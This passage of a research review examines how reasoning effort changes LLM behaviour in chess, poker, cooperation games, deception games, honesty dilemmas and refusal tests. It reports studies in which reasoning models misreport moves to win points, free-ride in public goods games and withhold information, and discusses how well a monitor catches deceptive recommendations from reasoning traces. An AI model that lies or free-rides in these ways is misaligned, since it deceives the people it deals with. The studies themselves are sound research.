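In a separate test against programs with fixed strategies, telling models how their opponent would play gained them an average of 0.72 chips per game. This was more than any gain from extra reasoning effort, although the games and opponents differed. With this information, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to about 1 on a scale from the worst possible response (0) to the best (1). The models could exploit a strategy once they knew it but had trouble inferring it from one deal.

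### Winning at chess

The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models is much larger in chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 reasoning models with 29 non-reasoning models, each playing 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. On average, the reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and the non-reasoning models won 0.7%.

Much of this gap arose because non-reasoning models often failed to finish their games. They lost 71.9% of games because they failed to follow instructions, for example by repeatedly submitting invalid moves, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. Reasoning models also played much better chess, winning about 60% of their remaining games, while non-reasoning models won about 2.5% of theirs.

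Raising a model's effort setting also improved its play. The share of o4-mini's moves that were blunders, meaning that they cut its estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, fell from 11.2% at low effort to 4.2% at medium effort. Across four models, moving from low to high effort raised scores against the random opponent by up to 20 points, with a draw counting as half a win.

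These were still weak players. Kolasani and colleagues estimated that o3 at low effort had an Elo rating of 758. The strongest engine setting it faced had a rating of about 1,375, so its expected score per game was:

1 / (1 + 10^((1375 − 758) / 400)) ≈ 0.03

How the researchers presented the game could matter as much as effort. In the standard version, models had to request the board and the list of legal moves before choosing a move. The table shows how two models scored against the random opponent when the researchers changed this.

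| Version of the test | Grok 3 Mini, low effort | o4-mini, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board written in FEN, a compact chess notation | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| No access to a list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

With only 30 games per result, differences of a few points could easily be luck. But changing the notation raised o4-mini's score by about 22 points, slightly more than the largest gain from extra reasoning effort. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok's score sharply but may have helped o4-mini. A measured benefit of reasoning in chess may therefore apply only to the way the board was presented in that test.

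### Letting a chat model think first

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compared the same non-reasoning models with and without written reasoning. In Bullet mode, a model had to give its move immediately, and the software rejected any visible reasoning. In Blitz mode, it could reason first.

When models were given a list of legal moves, Blitz mode raised GPT-4.1's rating from 1583 to 1686, Qwen3-235B-A22B's from 1369 to 1483, and DeepSeek-V3's from 1382 to 1553. Each gain is less than two standard errors, but all three models improved. A player choosing legal moves at random was rated 1524, so reasoning only brought DeepSeek-V3 from well below random play to about the same level.

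Liu and colleagues conclude that banning written reasoning severely impairs a model's chess. Their test of single moves in 1,000 positions gives less clear results. In the table, a move is good if the chess engine Stockfish rated it among the top three.

| Model | Good moves, Bullet | Good moves, Blitz | Legal moves without a list, Bullet | Legal moves without a list, Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
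| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 74.0% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5% | 26.1% | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.1% | 26.7% | 56.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 17.8% | 24.9% | 69.1% | 64.2% |

The good-move columns come from the test with a list of legal moves. In that test, reasoning hardly changed GPT-4.1's choices but helped the other three models. Without a list, three of the four models made legal moves less often when they could reason first. Models trained to reason made legal moves more reliably without a list, with DeepSeek-R1 doing so 82.5% of the time and o3 98.0%.

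However, not all models trained to reason were good at chess. On puzzles that required a sequence of correct moves, o3 solved 55.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 14.0%. Training on chess itself raised the small model Qwen3-8B from a rating of 1335 to 1776, a much bigger gain than any model got from switching to Blitz mode. None of the language models beat Maia-1100, a chess engine that plays at the level of a human amateur. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ratings are weak evidence about current models.

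Token limits can also make effort levels harder to compare. In Epoch AI's chess-puzzle benchmark, a model that uses up its token budget before choosing a move has to answer immediately at its lowest reasoning effort. A score listed under high effort may therefore include some low-effort moves.

### More moves considered, but not further ahead

Extra reasoning effort seems to help models consider more options, but they still don't look very far ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. GPT-OSS-120B considered more possible moves and replies, and won more often, at high effort than at medium effort.

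Across the 14 models whose full traces were available, the deepest line of play in each trace averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's move separately. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 moves for people playing the same game. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more, but looking deeper had no additional effect. A formula that left out everything after a model's own next move predicted its choices better than one that used the whole trace.

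The GPT-OSS result is good evidence that a higher effort setting improves play, because the weights were the same. Chen and colleagues also treat it as causal evidence that more search improves play. But a longer trace also gives the model more chances to detect a threat or correct a misreading of the board, so the larger search may not be the reason it won.

The four-in-a-row study's findings may still be compatible with GENSTRAT, where planning ahead was associated with higher margins. A trace could earn GENSTRAT's top planning score with just two "if this happens" statements about later play, and the models in the four-in-a-row study usually looked about that far ahead.

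Shallow planning would help explain why high effort isn't enough in Connect Four, where threats can take many moves to build. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 at high effort against a program that chose each move by simulating 5,000 continuations. Each model played ten games and lost or drew them all, making about ten moves per game on average. All three won every game against a random opponent. Ten games per model is a small sample, and without a low-effort condition we can't tell how much reasoning helped.

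### Poker and Diplomacy

The main poker studies of 2026 varied factors other than reasoning, so they don't establish how much it helps. *PokerSkill* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort and two Claude models with maximum thinking, and varied how much expert guidance the prompt contained. *Poker Arena* compared seven models and tested the effect of memory.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested one reasoning model, o4-mini, alongside several non-reasoning models. Each model played 100 games against each of four traditional poker programs. In Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, o4-mini lost an average of 2.6 chips per 100 games, while GPT-4.1-mini won 14.0 and GPT-4o won 9.0. In Limit Texas Hold'em, all three lost, and o4-mini did only slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini.

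An AI judge nevertheless gave o4-mini's explanations the highest scores in both games. *Poker Arena* reports a similar mismatch. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first in 14 of 50 sessions but ranked fifth of seven on the study's average score for strategic reasoning, so scores for explanations or reasoning are a poor substitute for game results.

Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray them, would be a better test of reasoning about other people's intentions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that larger models played best, but it compared different models rather than reasoning modes.

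### From card games to markets and negotiations

Skill at GENSTRAT's betting games seems to carry over to other competitive settings. Shadarevian and colleagues built six new games: three card games, a board game, a market in which two players compete over products, and a contract negotiation over four issues. Ten models played them, and the researchers compared each ranking with the original leaderboard. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.78 for the market, 0.82 for the negotiation and 0.95 for all six games combined. LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers, was less predictive, with a correlation of 0.72.

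These results make it more plausible that extra effort would also help in a market or negotiation, but the researchers didn't vary effort in the new games. The best evidence is still the four small comparisons in card games, where the players had no shared interests and never met again.

In the negotiation, stronger models kept more of the value for themselves, and weaker models made almost all the deals that left a model worse off than walking away. The betting leaderboard was less predictive of how much value the two sides created together, with a correlation of 0.54.

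The scoring also leaves out how much the two firms earn in total, which matters in a market. As in the card games, the researchers measured strength by the difference between the two players' earnings, so two firms that earn the same amount score zero whether they both keep prices high or fight a price war.

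## Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Several early reasoning models cooperated far less than their non-reasoning counterparts in games where players can all gain by working together. In one of these games, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. But turning reasoning on within the same Claude or Gemini model has changed cooperation by only a few percentage points, and newer reasoning models cooperate readily with partners who also cooperate. The card games can't test whether reasoning reduces cooperation because they are zero-sum.

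### The public goods game

Suppose four players each have 100 points. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to keep the points or put them all into a shared pot. The organiser doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, including any who gave nothing.

| Other players who give | Your points if you give | Your points if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
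| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

If everyone gives, each player ends with 200 points. If only one player keeps their points, that player ends with 250 and the other three with 150 each. If nobody gives, each player ends with 100. Keeping always earns a player 50 points more than giving, but each gift raises the group's total by 100.

If player *i* starts with *e* points and gives *cᵢ*, the multiplier is α and the group has *N* players, then the player ends with:

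*e* − *cᵢ* + α(*c*₁ + … + *c_N*) / *N*

A player gets back α/*N* points for each point they give. Here that is 2/4, or half a point, so a player who cares only about their own points gives nothing. If the organiser multiplied the pot by five instead of two, each point given would return 1.25 points, and the same player would give everything.

A prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict with two players, as in the earlier example of two firms setting prices.

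### GPT-4o gives and o1 keeps

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran this four-player game once per trial, along with a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and makes no decision. The prompts labelled the choices in the other two games "Option A" and "Option B". They didn't specify whether the model should maximise its own points, the group's points or anything else.

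The researchers compared four pairs of models or modes, running each model or mode 100 times per game. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Pair | Average points given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 49.6, 42.0 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47.3, 29.7 | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
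| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8, 27.6 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 41.0, 32.1 | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740.

These figures fit a group's combined gain, not the points its players held at the end. Four players who kept everything for ten rounds would together hold 4,000 points, and full cooperation would add 4,000 more. The GPT-4o groups therefore seem to have achieved about 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups about 19%, which matches o1's cooperation rate of roughly 20%. Including the points they received each round, the GPT-4o groups would have held 7,932 points and the o1 groups 4,740, a large difference but much less than fivefold.

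In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on, while o1 gave somewhat more. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish others. When one participant took points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98 of 100 trials and o1 did so in 59. But the reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts in some games and less in others.

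### How much of the fall comes from reasoning?

Three of the four comparisons are between separate models, so later training could explain some or all of their differences. The researchers could turn reasoning on and off only in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With reasoning on, its cooperation in the public goods game was 6 percentage points lower, about the smallest change that 100 trials per mode could detect. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 was 76 points.

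Reasoning had a clearer effect in the dictator game, where Claude gave away about 9 points fewer when it reasoned. That difference is slightly larger than the one between GPT-4o and o1. So reasoning seems to have made Claude less generous, although Claude still cooperated almost every time in the other two games.

DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, is an exception because it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. The results also come from only one wording of each game. Repeating the same prompt 100 times can show that a model responds to it consistently, but not that the model would respond the same way if the researchers described the game differently.

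Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o write out its reasoning in a set number of steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 0.96 to 0.33 with 15 steps, and most of the drop occurred by five or six. Because the weights stayed the same, this is much better evidence about the effect of reasoning than the comparison with o1. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in at least one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The game's instructions did not tell it to put its own interest first. GPT-4o may have adopted that goal because it thought harder about the problem, or because the request for a step-by-step analysis led it to imitate a game theory textbook.

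In another test, GPT-4o answered and was then asked to reflect, consider the outcomes and answer again. This cut cooperation by 57.7%. The model nearly always gave points at first, so almost any change of mind would have reduced cooperation. A request to reconsider may also suggest that the first answer was wrong. Making the same request in a game where GPT-4o usually keeps its points would show whether reflection makes it less generous or just less likely to stick to its answer.

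### When players can punish free-riders

A player who expects punishment may have a selfish reason to contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) made punishment possible in a 15-round game played by seven copies of the same model. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Players could contribute tokens to their own group's pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members.

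In one of the groups, members could reward or punish each other, and each had another 20 tokens for this. Each token spent either gave another member one token as a reward or took three from them as a punishment.

If all seven players joined that group, a free-rider would save about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it had saved. But each of the six would prefer the others to pay for the punishment.

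The table counts a player as free-riding in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, of 20 | Free-riding | Chose the group with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
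| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The four non-reasoning models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. In the earlier experiment that the game is based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens, about as much as Llama.

In the three rows for o3-mini, however, the average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, and at medium effort it never fell to the free-riding level. The high-effort result is weak evidence because it comes from a single run. But these rows are the study's only comparison within the same model, and they don't support the idea that more reasoning lowers contributions.

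o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, but its average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round at low effort to 41.5 at medium and 37.0 at high. Players would have earned 40 each if everyone had contributed nothing and punished nobody. Contributions always increase the group's total, and rewards only move tokens between players, so punishment must have caused the loss. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

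The researchers also asked the models to justify every decision, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into four broad types:

- Economic reasoning, such as maximising one's own payoff or following an equilibrium.
- Social cooperation, such as helping the group or following a norm.
- Risk management, such as avoiding punishment or complicated choices.
- Control and strategy, such as influencing other players or trying something to learn from it.

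Players whose cooperation grew over time used cooperative arguments more often than players whose cooperation collapsed, by 63 percentage points. Those whose cooperation collapsed, a pattern typical of o1-mini, appealed more often to equilibrium play (by 32 points) and free-riding (by 28 points). In one example, o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would "maximize my own payoff". The models wrote these explanations for the researchers, so they are not the models' hidden reasoning traces. A model that has decided to contribute nothing will naturally mention free-riding when it has to explain why, so the explanations can't establish what caused the decision.

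Unlike o1-mini, o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly contributed about ten tokens whatever the others did. This looks more like a fixed habit of choosing a middle amount than calculated selfishness.

### Newer models respond to their partners

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) found little sign that newer reasoning models cooperate less overall. Models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 56.8% of the time and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7% of the time. Among OpenAI's models, the cooperation rate rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2.

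Each partner followed one of two strategies. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating, while never earning less than the model. The three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones.

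Before the first round, the researchers also told the models whether their partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. The newer models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners who had a cooperative reputation and 41.5% of the time with those who had a competitive one. After each round, the models saw a picture of the partner's face expressing an emotion such as joy or anger. These expressions affected the older models' choices but had no clear overall effect on the newer models.

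The researchers then changed the payoffs to create a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does.

| Model's choice, partner's choice | Model's points, prisoner's dilemma | Model's points, harmony game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 5 | 8 |
| Cooperate, defect | 2 | 7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7 | 7 |
| Defect, defect | 3 | 3 |

The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time in the harmony game, often because they matched a partner who had defected. The newer models cooperated every time. Some of the older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have come from copying their partner without fully accounting for the payoffs.

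Long reasoning traces don't seem to explain the improvement. The newer models still cooperated throughout the harmony game when de Melo and colleagues set them to minimum effort, except that Claude once switched to defecting in round 5 after its partner defected four times in a row. None of the six open-weight models in the study cooperated fully in this game, although two were "Thinking" versions. The three leading models may have learned during training to recognise the best move.

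The newer models differed most in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 last rounds and GPT-5.2 in none. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 55, including 26 of 30 with partners who had a good reputation and 9 of 30 with those who had a bad one. GPT-5.2's choice maximized its own points, while Claude gave up two points each time. Both models reasoned at high effort or above, so a lot of reasoning doesn't lead every model to the same choice.

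De Melo and colleagues point out that the older and newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but didn't ask this of the older models in the main runs. Their results are good evidence that a reasoning model can be highly cooperative, but weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

### Switching reasoning on in one model

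The best evidence on whether reasoning makes models less cooperative comes from 2026 studies that compared the same model with and without reasoning. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open-weight models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, either answering with just an action or reasoning step by step first.

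| Model | Study | Cooperation, reasoning off or direct answer | Cooperation, reasoning on or step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Affonso | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Affonso | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | 100% | About 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | 100% | About 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | 100% | About 15% |
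| Llama 3 8B | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | About 2% | About 2% |

The approximate figures are converted from those of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who report how far play was from mutual defection on a scale from 0 to 2. Halving that distance gives the copies' cooperation rate if both cooperate equally often.

In Affonso's two comparisons, reasoning had almost no effect on cooperation, but it improved both models' scores in games that test strategic depth, such as guessing a number based on what others will guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less forgiving, cooperating after 11.1% of its opponents' defections with reasoning off and 6.6% with it on.

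The choice of model mattered much more, with cooperation ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation than reasoning does. That conclusion is less certain than the two same-model results, because Affonso lists GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro as models without thinking, although reasoning can't be turned off in either. Some of the apparent differences between developers may therefore be due to reasoning. Affonso also found DeepSeek-R1 slightly more cooperative than DeepSeek-V3, the opposite of what Li and Shirado found.

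Reasoning made little difference to Claude Haiku and Gemini but a large difference to three of the open-weight models. One likely reason is that Affonso's models could write visible text before choosing, even with reasoning off. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked for only an action name, so their models had much less room to reason in the direct condition.

Their prompt may also have increased the effect. It stated that mutual defection was the game's equilibrium, so a model that reasoned step by step could simply have followed that hint. Removing the hint made almost no difference to direct answers, but the researchers didn't report the same check for step-by-step answers. When the models reasoned in a private scratchpad instead, the three larger ones still cooperated in roughly 40% to 70% of rounds, varying widely between runs. The smallest model's cooperation rose to about 22%.

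The 100% cooperation in direct answers was largely a response to the word "Cooperate". With a neutral description, the three larger models still cooperated in every or nearly every round. When the researchers also replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. Part of what step-by-step reasoning removed may therefore have been a habit tied to the word "Cooperate". This can't explain GPT-4o's 96% in Li and Shirado's experiment, where the options had neutral labels.

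Models can also become less cooperative when they aren't reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 87% of prisoner's dilemma decisions when it saw no earlier rounds, but in only 25% when it saw the last 80. Three other models cooperated essentially every time, no matter how many earlier rounds they saw.

### Selfishness or correct play?

These results leave two explanations for why some models cooperate less when they reason. Reasoning might make a model more selfish, so that it puts its own points ahead of the group's. Or the model might already treat its own points as the score, as players do in most games, and reasoning might just help it find the move that scores best.

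Both explanations predict that a model will keep its points in a single public goods game. The harmony game can't tell them apart either, because even a perfectly selfish player would cooperate there. But the harmony game results do count against the simpler idea that reasoning makes models defect regardless of the payoffs.

The dictator game is slightly better evidence for selfishness, because the model doesn't have to predict anyone's choice. Reasoning was associated with smaller gifts in all four of Li and Shirado's pairs, including the Claude pair, which used the same weights with and without reasoning. But a model that treats the game as a contest for points would also give less once it had thought about the rules. Correct play depends on the player's goal, which Li and Shirado's prompts didn't specify. De Melo and colleagues came closer to specifying one by telling the models that their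 points would become tickets for a $30 lottery.

A better test would vary the stated goal and the reasoning mode together, using one model in the public goods game.

| Instruction | Prediction if reasoning makes models selfish | Prediction if reasoning improves play |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own points | Gives less | Gives less |
| Maximise the group's total | Gives less | Gives more |
| No stated goal | Gives less | Depends on the goal the model assumes |

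The second row is the important one. Researchers would need a game in which the model gives about half the time with reasoning off, since a model that already gives 99% of the time has almost no room to give more. They could also raise the multiplier from two to five, which would make giving the best choice even for a selfish player. A model that keeps its points when the multiplier is two but gives them when it is five is probably calculating its own payoff. A model that keeps them in both cases has misunderstood the game or is following a habit.

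Affonso planned to test different goals but didn't run those conditions at scale. The other studies of these games didn't vary the goal and the reasoning mode together.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) removed the temptation to free-ride by giving agents a shared objective and letting them help each other at no loss to themselves, yet some models still withheld information. The study examined 8,807 private thoughts and found that the weaker performers often withheld information deliberately, for example by asking for what they needed first and sharing only in return. Such withholding isn't necessarily deceptive, but it is hard to defend as correct play when agents share an objective and lose nothing by helping. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show whether reasoning caused the withholding. Repeating it with reasoning on and off in one model would help answer that.

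## Does reasoning make models more deceptive or easier to misuse?

The evidence is mixed. Models trained to reason lie about their moves more often than their non-reasoning counterparts in games where lying can win points. But when models reason before advising someone on an everyday dilemma, they recommend honesty more often. Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.1 slightly more reliable at refusing harmful requests, while its effect on how well models resist attacks by third parties has varied across models and tests.

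Most of these results measure propensity, not how convincing a model's lies are or how useful its harmful answers would be.

### Lying about a move

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models in games where a false message could benefit the model. In the main game, Matching Pennies, the model secretly chooses A or B, then sends the other player a message before that player chooses. The model gets 20 points if the choices match, and the other player gets 20 if they differ. The prompt tells the model to earn as many of its own points as possible and doesn't mention lying.

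Suppose the model chooses A and writes that it chose B. An opponent that relies on the message will choose A to differ from B, and the model wins. The researchers counted a message as a misreport if it named the option the model had not chosen.

Each model played Matching Pennies 144 times, and did the same in four variations:

- Stag Hunt, a game in which both players can get their best result at once.
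- A game in which every outcome is worth zero points.
- Matching Pennies with the message sent after the opponent has chosen, when it can't affect the result.
- Matching Pennies with the reminder that "lying is morally wrong".

Of the 18 models in the study, 11 misreported significantly more in ordinary Matching Pennies than in the game with nothing at stake. The same 11 also misreported more when their message could still affect the opponent's choice than when it couldn't. They were all four reasoning models and seven of the 14 others.

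Two reasoning models, Qwen3 30B Thinking and Magistral Small, allow a closer comparison because they have non-reasoning counterparts, Qwen3 30B Instruct and Mistral Small. Both reasoning models misreported substantially more than their counterparts in Matching Pennies. They also misreported significantly more in that game than in Stag Hunt, while neither counterpart did. The moral reminder significantly reduced misreporting in eight of the 18 models, including both of these reasoning models.

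The highest misreporting rate for any model in Matching Pennies was roughly 50%, which could be good play. Suppose the model chooses A and B equally often, and ℓ is the chance that its message is false. An opponent who knows ℓ can either believe every message or assume the opposite, so the opponent's best chance of winning is:

max(ℓ, 1 − ℓ)

This is lowest at ℓ = 1/2, when the messages carry no information. Against an opponent who believes everything, the model should lie every time. Taylor and Bergen mention the first possibility but say much stronger evidence is needed. A model that wrote A or B at random would also misreport half the time, but that wouldn't explain why the rates fell when lying had no benefit.

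Taylor and Bergen describe their evidence as correlational because the reasoning versions typically get more training overall. Two of their reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, have adjustable reasoning effort, so running each at several levels would have allowed a comparison within the same model.

As with cooperation, it's unclear whether reasoning changes a model's goals or just helps it pursue the goal it has, because the prompt set the goal and lying was a good way to reach it. Small changes in wording also mattered. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B that its opponent could see both players' possible points, it misreported significantly less.

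### Reasoning towards honesty

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found the opposite effect using dilemmas instead of games. In one, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced. The person can correct the manager and lose a raise, or accept the praise. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000 to change how much honesty would cost.

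They tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. In one condition, they measured the probabilities the model gave to options A and B immediately after the dilemma. In the other, the model first wrote out its reasoning, in some runs for a set length of between 1 and 64 sentences. The first condition left no room for visible reasoning, which makes it a cleaner control than using a provider's setting to turn reasoning off.

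Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them significantly more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but its low, medium and high settings gave almost the same results.

Some of the shift towards honesty appeared as soon as the prompt asked for reasoning, before the model had written any, so the reasoning itself doesn't explain all of it. The request may have signalled that the question was a serious moral one.

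The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict Gemma 3 27B's final recommendation from its reasoning, with any sentence that revealed the decision removed. It identified about 97% of the traces that led to an honest recommendation and 53% of those that led to a deceptive one. Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance, but this undersells the predictions. The sample was half honest and half deceptive, so when Gemini predicted deception, it was right this often:

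0.53 / (0.53 + 0.03) ≈ 95%

Someone monitoring these traces would have raised few false alarms but missed nearly half of the deceptive recommendations. Many of the traces for the missed recommendations read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable, so a model that keeps reasoning tends to drift towards honesty. Rewording the dilemma, sampling the answer again or adding noise to the model's internal activity all overturned deceptive answers more often than honest ones. But some of this difference would appear in any model that is usually honest. If 80 of 100 answers are honest, and sampling again turns four honest answers deceptive and four deceptive answers honest, then 5% of the honest answers and 20% of the deceptive ones have flipped, but the number of honest answers is still 80.

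This kind of instability can't make a model more honest overall, so it can't by itself explain the effect of reasoning. Better evidence comes from asking models for a decision after each sentence of a reasoning trace. They stuck with an honest answer for more sentences in a row than with a deceptive one, even in traces that ended in deception.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Taylor and Bergen | Yuan and colleagues |
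|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Separately trained siblings | The same model, answering immediately or after reasoning |
| Task | Win points against an opponent | Choose between two options in a dilemma |
| Dishonest behaviour | Sending a false message | Recommending deception |
| Result for reasoning | More lies where they can win points | More honest recommendations |

Yuan and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of reasoning at run time, because they kept the weights the same. But they measured recommendations, and a model that advises a person to be honest may still lie when doing a task itself. Taylor and Bergen measured what the models did, though only in an abstract game that rewarded lying.

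Both results could be right. In the game, the models were prompted to win points, and reasoning may have helped them work out that a false message could win some. In the dilemmas, honesty conflicted with personal gain, but the models weren't told to maximise anything, so reasoning may have led them to give more weight to the honesty they had learned in training. Running one model on both tasks, with reasoning on and off, would test this explanation.

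### Moral judgements

Madur tested moral judgement more broadly by giving five models 100 scenarios with reasoning on and off. The scenarios included trolley problems, loyalty to friends and modern questions such as predictive policing. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical theory behind it, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. The models were told to give the verdict before the explanation, so they had little room to think first when reasoning mode was off.

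Thirty of the scenarios formed ten groups of three. The scenarios in each group described the same case but differed in a detail about the person, such as religion or nationality. The last column shows the number of groups in which a model's verdict depended on that detail.

| Model | Verdicts that changed with reasoning | Ethical theories that changed | Inconsistent groups of 10, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
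| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 1, 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 1, 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 2, 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 3, 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2, 1 |

In all five models, reasoning changed the stated moral theory more often than the verdict, but it didn't consistently shift answers towards one theory. With reasoning, the share of answers naming utilitarianism rose from 43% to 48% for DeepSeek and from 30% to 34% for GPT-5.5, but neither change was significant. The share barely changed for the other three models.

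Even the changes in verdict may be partly noise. Madur asked each question three times in each mode and compared the majority verdicts, but the three answers within a single mode differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Claude's 1% is also weak evidence about longer reasoning, because its traces were short.

Madur concludes that reasoning substantially reduces inconsistency between demographic groups. This is encouraging, but the whole improvement comes from four groups across five models. The measure also can't show whether minorities had been receiving the harsher verdicts.

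With reasoning off, the models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. Turning it on raised the average number of model pairs that agreed on these from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur had selected these 21 because the models disagreed on them, so the models would probably have agreed more on some of them in any second run. Reasoning also produced disagreement on four of the other 79 scenarios, and agreement across all 100 was almost unchanged.

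### Harmful requests

A model has to refuse selectively, because refusing everything would prevent misuse but make it useless. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports how the model handles both harmful and harmless requests, with and without extended thinking.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Refusals of harmless requests, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
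|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.45% (±0.46) | 99.06% (±0.36) | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96.88% (±0.65) | 97.67% (±0.56) | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Opus 4.1's improvement of 0.61 percentage points looks tiny, but it means that harmful responses fell from 1.55% to 0.94%, or by about two-fifths. If the margins are 95% intervals and the two results are independent, the margin on the difference is:

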